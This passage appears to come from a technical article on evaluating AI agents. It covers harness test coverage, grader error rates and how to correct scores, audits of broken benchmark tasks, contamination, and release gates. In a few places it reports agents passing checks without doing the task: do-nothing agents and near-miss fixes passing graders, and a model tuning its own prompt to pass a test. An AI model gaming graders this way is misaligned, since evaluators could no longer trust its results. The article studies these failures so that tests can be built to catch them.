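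Lin and colleagues introduced faults into customer-service agents by rewriting one passage of the policy at a time. Their tests found all eight faults in the airline agent and four of eight in the retail agent, while tests from an earlier system, AgentEval, found five and two. Lin and colleagues' suites were more than three times as large, so the results don't fairly compare the quality of the tests, but they do show why coverage matters. For the three airline faults that AgentEval's suite missed, it had 0, 3 and 1 tests of the affected rule, while the larger suite had 7, 13 and 13. Both suites missed four of the retail faults, including changes to the rules on passing customers to a person and on acceptable reasons for cancelling.

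Someone has to check generated tests like these before using them. Depending on the domain, between 63% and 83% of Lin and colleagues' tests were valid and had an expected behaviour that came from the agent's instructions, tools or knowledge base.

Planted faults can also be too easy to catch. The checks in *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) caught all 30 faults injected into made-up cases and rejected none of the 25 correct ones. Gupta calls this coverage of the suite he wrote, not a measure of accuracy in production.

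### How thoroughly developers test the harness

An agent can also fail because of a bug in its harness. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how well developers test harness code in ten open-source agents, each with at least 10,000 stars on GitHub. The ten include the coding agents OpenHands and Aider, the web agent Browser Use and the general-purpose agent OpenClaw.

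The study focuses on harness code that depends on the model's output. When the model asks to call a tool, for example, the lines that read the tool's name, find the tool and unpack its arguments depend on what the model wrote, while a line that created a session folder beforehand does not. The researchers built a program that starts wherever the harness receives a model's reply and traces every later line that uses the reply or runs only because of its contents. On average, the traced code contained 22% of an agent's lines and 32% of its branches, which are the alternative paths at each decision in the code. Mistakes in this code can send the wrong instruction to a tool or lose the tool's result.

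The developers' own tests ran 44% of these lines and 41% of these branches on average. The mutation score was 34%, so the tests missed about two thirds of the planted faults, either because no test ran the faulty code or because no test checked its result closely enough to fail.

| Agent | Lines covered | Branches covered | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| Roo Code | 68% | 62% | 61% |
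| OpenClaw | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| OpenHands | 55% | 53% | 42% |
| Aider | 54% | 49% | 35% |
| SWE-agent | 45% | 44% | 24% |
| Browser Use | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| PR-Agent | 27% | 26% | 17% |
| GPT Researcher | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | 5% | 7% | 4% |

These figures describe software tests of the harness, not functional evaluations with a live model. All ten projects rely heavily on mocks, stand-ins that return replies the developer wrote in advance. A mock makes a test repeatable and cheap to run, and it can produce a malformed tool call on demand, which a good model might do only once in a thousand runs. But a mock can't show whether the real model understands the refund policy, so even Kimi Code's 93% isn't evidence that its model makes good decisions.

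Kimi Code's developers wrote reusable helpers that build realistic model replies and sequences of replies. These make it easier to test code deep inside the harness. Xiong and colleagues took a similar approach with HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for code that the existing tests don't reach. The model gets guidance on what each part of the harness requires from the others, and can look up the relevant definitions. In two hours per project, the new tests raised line coverage of the code that depends on model output by an average of 26 percentage points.

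The researchers also tried each system on 250 bugs that developers had already fixed, telling it which function or class to test. HarnessTester's tests exposed 43 of the bugs, compared with 15 without the guidance and definitions, and two for the best general-purpose test generators. Finding 43 of 250 is still modest, given that HarnessTester was told where to look. On recent versions of the agents, HarnessTester found 122 bugs, 88 of them new. Developers had confirmed 69 of the new ones by the time the paper came out.

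One of the confirmed bugs was in Browser Use, which saves a history of what the agent did and masks passwords and other secrets in it. The masking code skipped lists inside other lists, so a secret stored there was saved unmasked. A functional evaluation would probably never catch this, because the agent can complete its task even though the harness writes the secret to disk.

### Does higher coverage find more failures?

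Evidence from ordinary software suggests that code coverage is a poor target. Larger test suites tend to have higher coverage and also find more faults, but *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a study by Inozemtseva and Holmes in which coverage had no strong correlation with a suite's effectiveness once they controlled for its size. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) likewise found no consistent relationship between the share of code that model-written tests ran and the faults they detected. Killing mutants, which means detecting small changes deliberately made to the code, is a better sign because it correlates with finding real faults, as *Who Verifies the Builder?* also notes.

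Tests may find more faults when they aim to cover the requirements rather than the code. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return −1 when its first number is larger than its second. If the programmer forgot this rule, the code contains no line for it, so tests can run every line without trying such a pair of numbers. In experiments on model-written programs, generated tests that aimed to cover every sentence of the programming task found 49% of the faults on one benchmark and 57% on another, while those that aimed to cover the code found 18% and 24%. These were short programs and not agents, but agents have the same problem. If the builder left a rule out of an agent's instructions, tests can cover every instruction without checking that rule.

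The closest test on agents suggests that judging the results matters more than the last few percentage points of coverage. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) generated tests for 16 multi-agent systems. The tests covered 97% of the possible interactions between agents and 91% of the behaviours within them, compared with 87% and 90% for existing tools. Despite this small difference, FLARE found 61 failures specific to multi-agent systems as well as five crashes, while the other tools found only two to six crashes each. FLARE works out what each agent is supposed to do and checks the logs against that. In one video-making system, the last agent finished the video but could not end the job because a setting stopped any agent from speaking twice in a row. The system kept looping without crashing, so a test that looked only for crashes could have run the faulty step and still passed.

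## How often is a pass or a failure the wrong verdict?

A test that reaches a faulty step helps only if the grader gives the right verdict, and graders are often wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts recheck 496 verdicts from four benchmarks of tool use. The experts disagreed with 92 (18.5%). The disagreement rate ranged from 9.8% on τ²-bench's retail tasks to 30.5% on LiveMCPBench, where a language model writes new grading criteria for every run.

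Zhu and colleagues distinguish task validity from outcome validity. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can complete a task when and only when it has the ability the designers want to test. It has outcome validity if the grader records a success when and only when the agent has completed the task. The first version of the headphones pair lacked task validity because the simulated customer had no order number to give, and it lacked outcome validity because the grader accepted a refund of both pairs.

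### How wrong verdicts change a score

Suppose the refund agent handles 70% of the requests in a large suite correctly, but the grader rejects 10% of its correct work and accepts 15% of its wrong work. In 100 trials, the grader will on average pass 63 of the 70 correct ones and 4.5 of the 30 wrong ones, so the measured pass rate is 67.5%. Although 11.5% of the verdicts are wrong, the measured rate is only 2.5 points too low because the 4.5 false passes offset most of the 7 false failures.

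The same grader distorts other agents' scores differently:

| True success rate | Good trials passed, per 100 | Bad trials passed, per 100 | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 | 12 | 30% |
| 60% | 54 | 6 | 60% |
| 70% | 63 | 4.5 | 67.5% |
| 95% | 85.5 | 0.75 | 86.25% |

It overrates weak agents, underrates strong ones, and shrinks every difference between agents by a quarter. Even a perfect agent would score only 90%.

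If the shop knows the grader's error rates, it can work backwards. Let *m* be the measured pass rate, *f* the false-failure rate and *g* the false-pass rate. The true rate *p* satisfies *m* = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*g*, so

*p* = (*m* − *g*) / (1 − *f* − *g*)

Here that is (0.675 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.70.

The formula requires *f* + *g* to be less than 1, which is true of any useful grader. It also assumes that the shop knows both rates accurately, which is doubtful with small samples. If the 15% comes from 40 labelled failures of which the grader passed six, the 95% interval for the false-pass rate is about 7% to 29%, and the corrected score could be anywhere from 63% to 73%. Finally, the formula assumes that the error rates are the same for the agent being scored as for the agents in the labelled sample. That is often untrue, because a stronger agent finds more solutions that the test's author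 didn't think of.

The shop can avoid that last assumption by rereading a random sample of this agent's own passes and another of its failures. In the example, 1 pass in 15 and about 1 failure in 5 are wrong. Subtracting the wrong passes from the pass rate and adding the wrong failures gives 67.5 − 4.5 + 7 = 70%.

Reviewing only the failures can make a score less accurate. If the shop corrected all seven false failures and never looked at the passes, the score would rise from 67.5% to 74.5%, which is further from the true score. Many published audits review only failures, so their corrections can only raise scores.

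### Correct work that fails

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected from SWE-bench in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks to screen out those with unfair tests or vague descriptions. By early 2026, the best score had almost stopped rising, at about 81%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's audit of the tasks that models were still failing.

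The audit covered 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible even for an excellent programmer.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. In one task, the model has to make pylint, a tool for checking Python code, read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function named "get_annotation", the name the original programmer chose, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails with an import error. Jimenez and colleagues had meant to exclude tasks like this from SWE-bench, but they missed this one.

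In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The task from sympy, a mathematics library, comes from a change that fixed three separate problems in one function. The description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often fix the problem described and still fail the tests.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, so it represents 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI chose tasks that a model tended to fail, and unfair tests are more common among those. The 362 tasks it didn't audit probably contain few tests that reject correct work, since o3 solved them consistently. Some of their tests could still be too lenient, which this audit would miss.

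CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, written by the benchmark's developers, reports that switching Claude Opus 4.5 to the Claude Code harness raised its score from 42% to 78%, and that correcting the grading then raised it to 95%. About two thirds of the increase therefore came from the harness rather than from correcting wrong verdicts, although Anthropic presents the increase mainly as a result of fixing grading bugs. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the original harness than with Claude Code.

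The developers ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval around their own results. When all three runs gave the same number, the interval had no width, so the grader wrongly rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Some other tasks allowed more than one sensible interpretation. After reading Opus 4.5's answers, the developers regraded eight tasks as passes and removed a ninth, whose dataset was no longer online.

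Nobody noticed these faults when the best agents scored about 20%, because few agents got far enough to run into them. The developers now recommend checking by hand the few tasks that a strong agent still fails. But they checked Opus 4.5's answers specifically, so the 95% isn't comparable with another model's score unless someone checks that model's answers as carefully.

### How can models pass broken tasks?

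After its first audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer and more realistic coding tasks. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two counts of broken tasks, both drawn from 286 tasks flagged by an automatic filter. In the first review, model-based investigators examined each flagged task in its software environment and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4%). In a separate review, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 (34.1%).

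A model could pass more than 70% of the tasks even if 30% are broken, because "broken" covers both impossible tasks and tasks whose tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, lax testing was the problem the engineers chose most often.

The engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken, so a model with an 80.3% pass rate must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Some of those tasks probably had overly strict tests or missing requirements rather than lenient tests. A model can sometimes guess the missing detail from the surrounding code, or it may have memorized the original solution.

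### Contamination

Contamination, where test tasks or their solutions were in a model's training data, doesn't necessarily make a verdict wrong. A model that recalls the original fix and writes it out has fixed the bug, and the grader is right to pass it. But the pass no longer shows that the model could fix a bug it hasn't seen before, so contamination breaks task validity.

Models are especially likely to have seen SWE-bench tasks or their solutions in training, because the tasks come from popular public software that people discuss widely. OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included a correct guess that Django, the web framework the task comes from, added this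 parameter around version 4.1.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task:

1. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, original fix and tests.
2. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of the task, and could change its approach after each reply.
3. A judge model rated how much the reply revealed that GPT-5 had not supplied.
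4. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, and researchers reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced some details that they could hardly have guessed. GPT-5.2 described an exact fix after seeing part of a task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of a task's fix from the task's identifier alone.

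The probe shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. The 31 nearly impossible tasks, about 6% of the benchmark, give a rough idea of the scale. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory.

The shop's refund pairs are private, so they are unlikely to be in a model's training data already. But Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that a company's test answers can end up among the documents its agent searches, and that the company may later train a model on its evaluation logs.

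### Wrong work that passes

Zhu and colleagues reviewed ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and none fully reported its limitations. The simplest fault was in τ-bench, where the customer in 38% of the airline tasks wants something the policy forbids, so the correct final state is an unchanged database. An agent that did nothing and returned empty replies passed all of these tasks. It therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than the 35% scored by an agent running on GPT-4o.

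This fault has been hard to remove. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, November 2026) tested the graders for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench. Doing nothing still earned full marks on 23 airline tasks. The audited version probably included corrections to many older tasks, because those corrections came in the same release that introduced the banking tasks.

The researchers also tried near-misses, made by removing one step from the reference solution or slightly changing one value. On 33 other tasks, the grader rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted at least one near-miss, and it caught only 53% of the near-misses on average. On 89 tasks, it judged every case correctly. In the one remaining task, the database should again stay unchanged, but the grader also checks the agent's replies for required information.

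Coding benchmarks have similar gaps. DeepSWE uses handwritten tests designed to accept any working solution, and Zhang and colleagues consider them the strongest official graders they examined. Yet when the researchers removed one block of changes from the original fix, it still got full marks on 36 of 106 tasks. When they removed a single line instead, it got full marks on 50 tasks, but on at least 18 of those the line was only a comment or documentation.

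In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong code that agents had submitted. They had a language model write more tests for SWE-bench tasks, then ran these tests on the original fix and on the agents' fixes that had passed. If an agent's fix behaved differently from the original, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

One task requires seaborn, a charting library, to fit a curve even when some data are missing. The original test covers only the case where a point is missing both coordinates. One agent's fix removed missing values from each coordinate separately, which works in that case but causes an error when only one coordinate is missing. The fix passed the original test but failed the new one.

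The new tests showed that the original tests were inadequate for 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 fixes that passed the original tests for those 26 tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. That percentage doesn't apply to the other 474 tasks. Yu and colleagues also found mistakes in the program that reads the test results, which had let through more wrong fixes. Correcting both problems changed the rank of 24.4% of the entries on the leaderboard.

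Zhu and colleagues found a larger effect in KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast code for graphics chips. Its tests varied the numbers in the input but not the input's shape or memory layout, so they overstated the rate of correct code by about 31 percentage points.

Agents sometimes pass a check without doing the task. Anthropic therefore advises designing tasks and graders so that passing requires solving the problem.

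### Rereading the verdicts

Audits of tasks show where wrong verdicts could occur, but finding out how often they do requires reading trials. Vaghasiya and colleagues found eight false failures and three false passes among 112 trials of τ²-bench's retail tasks. Nearly 10% of the verdicts were wrong, but the errors partly cancelled out, so the score was about 4.5 percentage points too low.

In one false failure, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost (the paper lists this airline task under retail). The agent correctly answers $708, but the grader fails it because the reply doesn't contain "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights. In one false pass, a customer wants to return two orders, and the agent transfers the customer to a staff member without processing either return. The grader passes the agent because the database is unchanged,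 which matches the expected result.

Dong and colleagues reread 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which agents use websites or desktop software. Of those verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% interval of 10% to 22%. In 16 cases the grader had rejected a good result, and in seven the task was broken. In one broken task, the agent was asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

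This 15.3% is a share of recorded failures, so it can't be used in the correction formula as a false-failure rate, which is a share of correct work. If an agent scored 60% and 15.3% of its recorded failures were really passes, correcting them would add about 6 points to its score. Correcting false passes would lower the score, but the audit didn't look for those.

The error rates also differed between benchmarks. Five of WebArena's 23 failure verdicts were wrong, compared with none of the 24 on WorkArena, which checks specific records in business software. But 24 verdicts are too few to rule out an error rate of one in eight on WorkArena. Two language models labelled every trial, and people then reviewed every case where the models disagreed and some where they agreed. This left 46 of the 150 trials labelled only by the models.

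### Corrected versions of the benchmarks

Most well-known agent benchmarks now have at least one corrected version. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the transcripts of 13 models on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and found errors in 25 of the tasks (*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*). Nine had a reference solution that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

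Without the flawed tasks, the models' average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that they passed a flawed task in all five trials less than 2% of the time. Agents tend to fail a flawed task in every trial, so repeating trials doesn't average out the error. However, the researchers based their criteria partly on tasks that almost every agent failed, so they were more likely to find errors that lower scores than errors that raise them.

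Evaluators can remove bad tasks or repair them. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) removed them from the airline set. Cuadron and colleagues repaired the annotations and policies and kept the full range of tasks. Repair takes more work, but removal can leave gaps in coverage, especially if the hardest tasks also have the most mistakes. In March 2026, Barres and colleagues released τ³-bench, which includes corrected airline, retail and telecom tasks.

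*Surfer 2* corrected 71 WebArena tasks, including one whose expected answer was 24 orders when the right number was 21. Developers who correct a benchmark while testing their own agent on it have an interest in the result, so an independent correction is better. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses WebArena-Verified, a separate release with audited tasks and answers, program-based graders and numbered versions of the data.

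OSWorld tests agents on desktop software, and some of its tasks broke when outside websites changed. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked, which lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points. Dong and colleagues sampled 57 failures from its successor, OSWorld-Verified, and judged that 10 had been wrongly marked as failures.

People and models carefully reviewed the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 before its release, but within months users had filed more than 50 reports of defects. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair of 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1. In 57% of the repaired tasks, the tests didn't match the instructions. In 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website, and in 29% the computing resources or environment were inadequate. Some tasks had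 more than one problem.

Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, 12.1%, according to the Terminal-Bench release note (2026). The two weakest of the 19 agents in Buchanan and colleagues' comparison scored slightly lower on the new version. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so fixing them helped only agents that could solve them. A single correction formula for all 19 agents would not have accounted for this difference. The ranking changed little, although some agents moved by up to three places.

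The audits measured different things, so their percentages aren't estimates of one common error rate:

| Audit | What reviewers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Vaghasiya and colleagues | 496 verdicts, both passes and failures | 18.5% wrong |
| Dong and colleagues | 150 recorded failures | 15.3% wrong |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 50 τ-bench airline tasks | 50% flawed |
| Buchanan and colleagues | 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks | 31% repaired |
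| OpenAI | 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks | About 30% broken |
| Zhang and colleagues | 146 τ²-bench airline and banking tasks | 38% accepted doing nothing or a near-miss |

A flawed task can still produce a correct verdict. An agent that does the whole job deserves its pass, even if the test would also have passed an agent that did half of it.

### Repairing the tests

The cheapest repair is to test the grader before testing any agent. Zhang and colleagues' method works for the shop too. For the kettle case, where the agent should refund $60 on order 1041, the shop could feed the grader these made-up trials:

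| What the agent does | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| Refunds $60 on order 1041 and confirms it (the reference solution) | Pass |
| Does the same, but looks up the order twice and words the reply differently | Pass |
| Does nothing | Fail |
| Refunds order 1042 instead | Fail |
| Claims to have refunded $60 but hasn't | Fail |
| Refunds order 1041 but never replies | Fail |

Testing a grader with only the reference solution would show whether it rejects everything, but not whether it accepts everything. Wrong solutions that are almost correct are the most informative tests, because they show how wrong an agent can be and still pass.

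The shop should also run a do-nothing agent on the whole suite and publish its score alongside the real agents' scores. It scores zero on the six original refund pairs because every pair requires a reply. If the grader checked only the database, it would pass two of the six, the refusal and the general question. Another useful baseline tells every customer that the shop refunds orders only up to 30 days after delivery. This baseline passes those two pairs even with the full grader, so a score of 33% on this suite is no evidence of skill.

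Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests by adding more, at an average cost of $1.60 per task in model fees, but people still had to review the differences.

Besides starting each trial from a clean environment, the shop should keep the tests and the reference solution out of the agent's reach. Zhu and colleagues also recommend freezing the environment when a benchmark is released instead of relying on live websites. Buchanan and colleagues removed outside dependencies where they could and fixed the versions of the rest. They also raised tight resource limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution needed. Even after these repairs, more than half of the failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. An agent that runs out of time may be able to do the task but too slow to finish within the limit.

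Private tasks protect against contamination. CORE-Bench's developers kept back a second set of papers to use once an agent passed 80% of the first, and have now opened it for evaluation. The papers are public, so a model may have read them, but it can't have learned which ones the test uses. OpenAI suggests putting published test data behind a password. It has also started using tasks that experts write privately, which are expensive because trained reviewers have to grade the results.

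Reading transcripts is still necessary. Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has examined the evaluation and read some transcripts, and it judges failures by whether they seem fair. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more exact test for coding tasks, which is whether a competent developer who had read only the prompt could reliably produce a solution that passes. The agent is at fault if it ignored a requirement stated in the prompt, but the task is at fault if the agent would have had to guess what the tests required.

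### Using models to audit tests

Language models can do much of the reading needed to find faulty tasks, but they raise many false alarms. Buchanan and colleagues used one agent to gather evidence about each task, another to identify a defect and propose a repair, and a third to challenge the finding and run the reference solution. The maintainers made the final decisions. Compared with the final release, the agents found 20 of the 28 repaired tasks (71.4% recall) and flagged about 15 others that the maintainers left alone (57.1% precision). The agents' findings had helped the maintainers choose the repairs, so an independent test might give lower figures.

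The number of such findings fell sharply when Zhang and colleagues checked them. Their model flagged 723 suspected defects in the graders of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks. A second model tried to refute each one, and 158 survived. The researchers could turn 70 of these into solutions and run them. They confirmed 36 and refuted two. Nearly all the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution itself didn't get full marks on their machines.

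One confirmed defect was in a data-processing task where the agent had to assign transactions to customers. The grader compared only five totals, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to an "unknown customer". An engineer can check a finding like this in minutes because it includes a wrong solution that passes.

Showing the auditor an agent's attempt can also help, since it may reveal an interpretation that the test's author missed. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) instructs the auditing model to treat an agent's program as one plausible reading of the task, without assuming it is right. Otherwise the auditor might blame the test for an agent's ordinary mistake.

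Graders that a model writes from scratch need the same checks. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, such graders usually rejected an agent that did nothing, but they also rejected far too much good work. The graders from the researchers' own system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on 33 Terminal-Bench tasks.

When an audit changes a verdict, the shop should record why. Gan and colleagues note the rule and the evidence behind each correction and keep both the raw and the corrected score. The shop should also give each corrected suite a new version number and rerun the old agent on it. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether a rise from 67% to 72% came from a better agent or a fairer test.

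## How do teams use functional evaluations in practice?

Once a team trusts its graders, it can run the suite whenever it changes the agent's prompt, tools or model. Anthropic recommends writing test pairs for a planned feature before the agent can pass them. The pairs serve as a specification, and the developers improve the agent until it passes.

### The working cycle

Suppose the shop decides that customers who receive a damaged item within the refund period may keep it and get half the price back. Work on the refund agent might go as follows:

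1. A product manager and a developer write 20 pairs for the new rule, including some in which the agent should refuse. The agent fails most of them because it has no tool for partial refunds.
2. The developer adds the tool and a paragraph to the system prompt. The agent now passes 13 pairs.
3. The team reads the transcripts of the seven failures. In five, the agent asked for a photo that the customer had already sent, so the developer rewords the prompt. In the other two, the grader rejected a correct refund, so the developer repairs the grader.
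4. The agent passes all 20 new pairs, but when the team reruns the old ones, order 1043 fails. The agent has offered half the price to a customer who missed the deadline. The developer corrects the prompt and runs everything again.
5. After the release, a customer reports one broken cup in an order of two items, and the agent refunds half the price of both. The team writes a pair for this case and confirms that the agent fails it before trying to fix the fault.

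Rerunning the old pairs catches damage that nobody was looking for. In an example from an Anthropic course, a developer edits a coding agent's standing instructions and drops a line about logging. The agent then writes code that logs a customer's name and phone number. One of the suite's nine checks fails, which blocks the change until the developer restores the line.

A model can do some of this work. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* describes a loop in which a language model keeps editing its own system prompt until a failing test passes, while the other tests check for new faults. The model may find wording that passes the test but helps with little else. To catch this, the shop could keep a few pairs out of the loop and run them only at the end.

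Many teams get stuck on the third step, turning failures into repairs. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, and 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One had a score of 4.6 out of ten but didn't know what had caused it. A tester told another team that its chatbot was patronizing, which was useful to know but didn't show whether to change the prompt, the persona or the length of the replies.

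Test pairs with specific expectations reduce this problem. If only the pair for an order of $201 fails, the developer knows which rule to look at, but not yet whether the prompt, the model or a tool caused the failure. One interviewee links every test to a written requirement, so that when a test fails, it is clear which requirement was not met.

### Measuring progress and catching regressions

The 20 pairs for damaged goods were first used to measure progress and later to catch new mistakes. Anthropic calls these two uses capability evaluations and regression evaluations. A capability suite contains tasks the agent often fails, so its score has room to rise. A regression suite contains tasks the agent already handles, so its pass rate should be close to 100%, and a drop suggests something has broken. When the agent gets good at the tasks in a capability suite, they can move to the regression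 suite.

Some capability suites stay hard for months. Anthropic often builds features that work only moderately well today, betting that a later model will do better. When a new model arrives, the team runs the suite to see which features have improved.

Google's coding agent Gemini CLI sorts individual tests in a similar way. According to its *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide*, every test is labeled as one that always passes, usually passes or usually fails. The guide tells developers not to give a new test the "always" label until nightly runs have produced some data. This is sensible, because an agent that passes a test only 80% of the time still has a 33% chance of passing it five times in a row.

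### Can a varying result block a release?

A release gate is a rule that blocks a new version if its test results are too poor. Ordinary software usually has to pass every test. Will Larson explains in *Building an internal agent* why this requirement was hard to apply to an agent.

Larson's team runs its evaluations on every proposed code change, alongside the ordinary unit tests. Each evaluation has an opening prompt, some background data and criteria for success. An LLM judges things like whether the reply was friendly, and a program checks which tools the agent called. The tools are mocks. The team copied most of this design from Sierra, whose customer-service agents Larson had introduced at the company Imprint.

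The results are informative when every evaluation passes or every one fails, but most runs fall in between. Larson attributes much of this to carelessly written prompts and mock results, and to workflows that let the model choose the order of steps when ordinary code could have set it. The team therefore uses the results as guidance and doesn't block changes because of them. Larson is considering, with some embarrassment, a rule that each evaluation must pass "at least once in three tries".

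To calculate the effect of such a rule, suppose a regression suite has 20 pairs, the agent passes each one 95% of the time, and the trials are independent. Suppose also that a bad change lowers the success rate on one pair to 50%.

| What each pair requires | Chance that the unchanged agent passes all 20 | Chance that the damaged pair fails |
|---|---|---|
| One pass in one trial | 36% | 50% |
| At least one pass in three | 99.8% | 12.5% |
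| At least two passes in three | 86% | 50% |
| Three passes in three | 5% | 87.5% |

Larson's rule would almost eliminate false alarms, but it would miss this regression seven times in eight. Requiring two passes out of three is better here because it catches the regression as often as a single trial does and reduces false alarms from 64% of runs to 14%.

A team can also compare the whole suite's pass rate with earlier runs, using enough pairs to detect the drop it cares about. Gemini CLI's *Release confidence strategy* requires that, before a preview version becomes the stable one, the ordinary tests pass, the preview has been out for a week, a release manager has completed a manual checklist, and the evaluation results are in line with the average of earlier runs. A series of slightly worse releases will gradually lower that average, so a team should also keep one old version as a fixed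 comparison.

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, gives a fuller record of a gate in use. The agent, a marketing assistant, had to meet five thresholds:

- It succeeds on at least 80% of tasks.
- It keeps track of earlier messages in at least 90% of research conversations.
- It passes at least 95% of safety tests.
- It cites evidence in at least 80% of the answers that need it.
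- At least 95% of its responses take less than 15 seconds.

A version that met every threshold could go ahead. If any result fell below 70% of its threshold, the gate rejected the version. Any other version went to an engineer.

Over four weeks and 38 runs, the gate rejected two versions, both for failing to cite evidence. Without the evidence threshold, it would have let both through. But the thresholds were loose. The agent normally succeeded on 92–95% of tasks, but a version that succeeded on only 81% would still have passed. A version that failed 30% of its safety tests would have gone to an engineer instead of being rejected outright. The gate could catch a breakdown but not a gradual decline. All the versions were internal, so the study doesn't show how well the approved ones served customers.

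Experienced teams can miss smaller declines too. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three separate changes. At first, neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use had reproduced the problems. One of the changes was an instruction in the system prompt to write less, which reduced code quality. Anthropic added it on 16 April and removed it four days later. InfoQ (2026) reports that the evaluation suite was too narrow to detect the 3% drop in quality, that many employees were using different versions from the public, and that one bug appeared only in old sessions. Anthropic now plans to run a broader suite on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to release changes gradually.

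A gate also needs someone who will act on its results. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees asked whether a bad score would lead the company to withdraw the product, and nobody would answer. The shop should therefore decide, before it sees any results, which ones will stop a release. Some, such as a single unauthorised refund, should stop it whatever the pass rate.

### Ownership and upkeep

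An evaluation suite needs an owner who can decide what counts as correct. At one company in van der Maden and colleagues' study, designers, product managers and engineers met to agree on what to measure and found that they had been talking about different things. They chose to measure whether answers were grounded in the customer's documents, partly because the product managers objected to that least. At Descript, the video-editing company, the product team defines the LLM judge's criteria, and people periodically check its verdicts. Anthropic likewise leaves most of the task writing to its experts and product teams.

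Suites become less informative as agents improve. Anthropic notes that a suite with a 100% pass rate can still catch regressions but can't show improvement. Improvement becomes harder to detect well before that point. An agent that goes from 96% to 98% has halved its failures, but on a suite of 50 pairs this changes only one result. Qodo, a code-review company, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests asked for code in a single attempt, while the model's gains were on longer tasks. Qodo then built an evaluation in which the model works as an agent, and the progress became much clearer.

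The usual remedy is to add harder pairs, but then the old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. Maiorano's suite grew from 59 scenarios to 133 during the study, many of them taken from employees' conversations with the agent, and the success rate fell as the scenarios got harder. A team that wants to track progress should separately report results on a core set of pairs that doesn't change.

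### What developers test in practice

Open-source agent projects are more likely to have conventional software tests than functional evaluations. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps in AI Agents* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined May 2026 snapshots of 157 agent projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. It found conventional tests in 87.3% of them, but evaluations, benchmarks or material resembling red-team tests in only 49.7%. The share with functional evaluations is probably lower, because that category is so broad.

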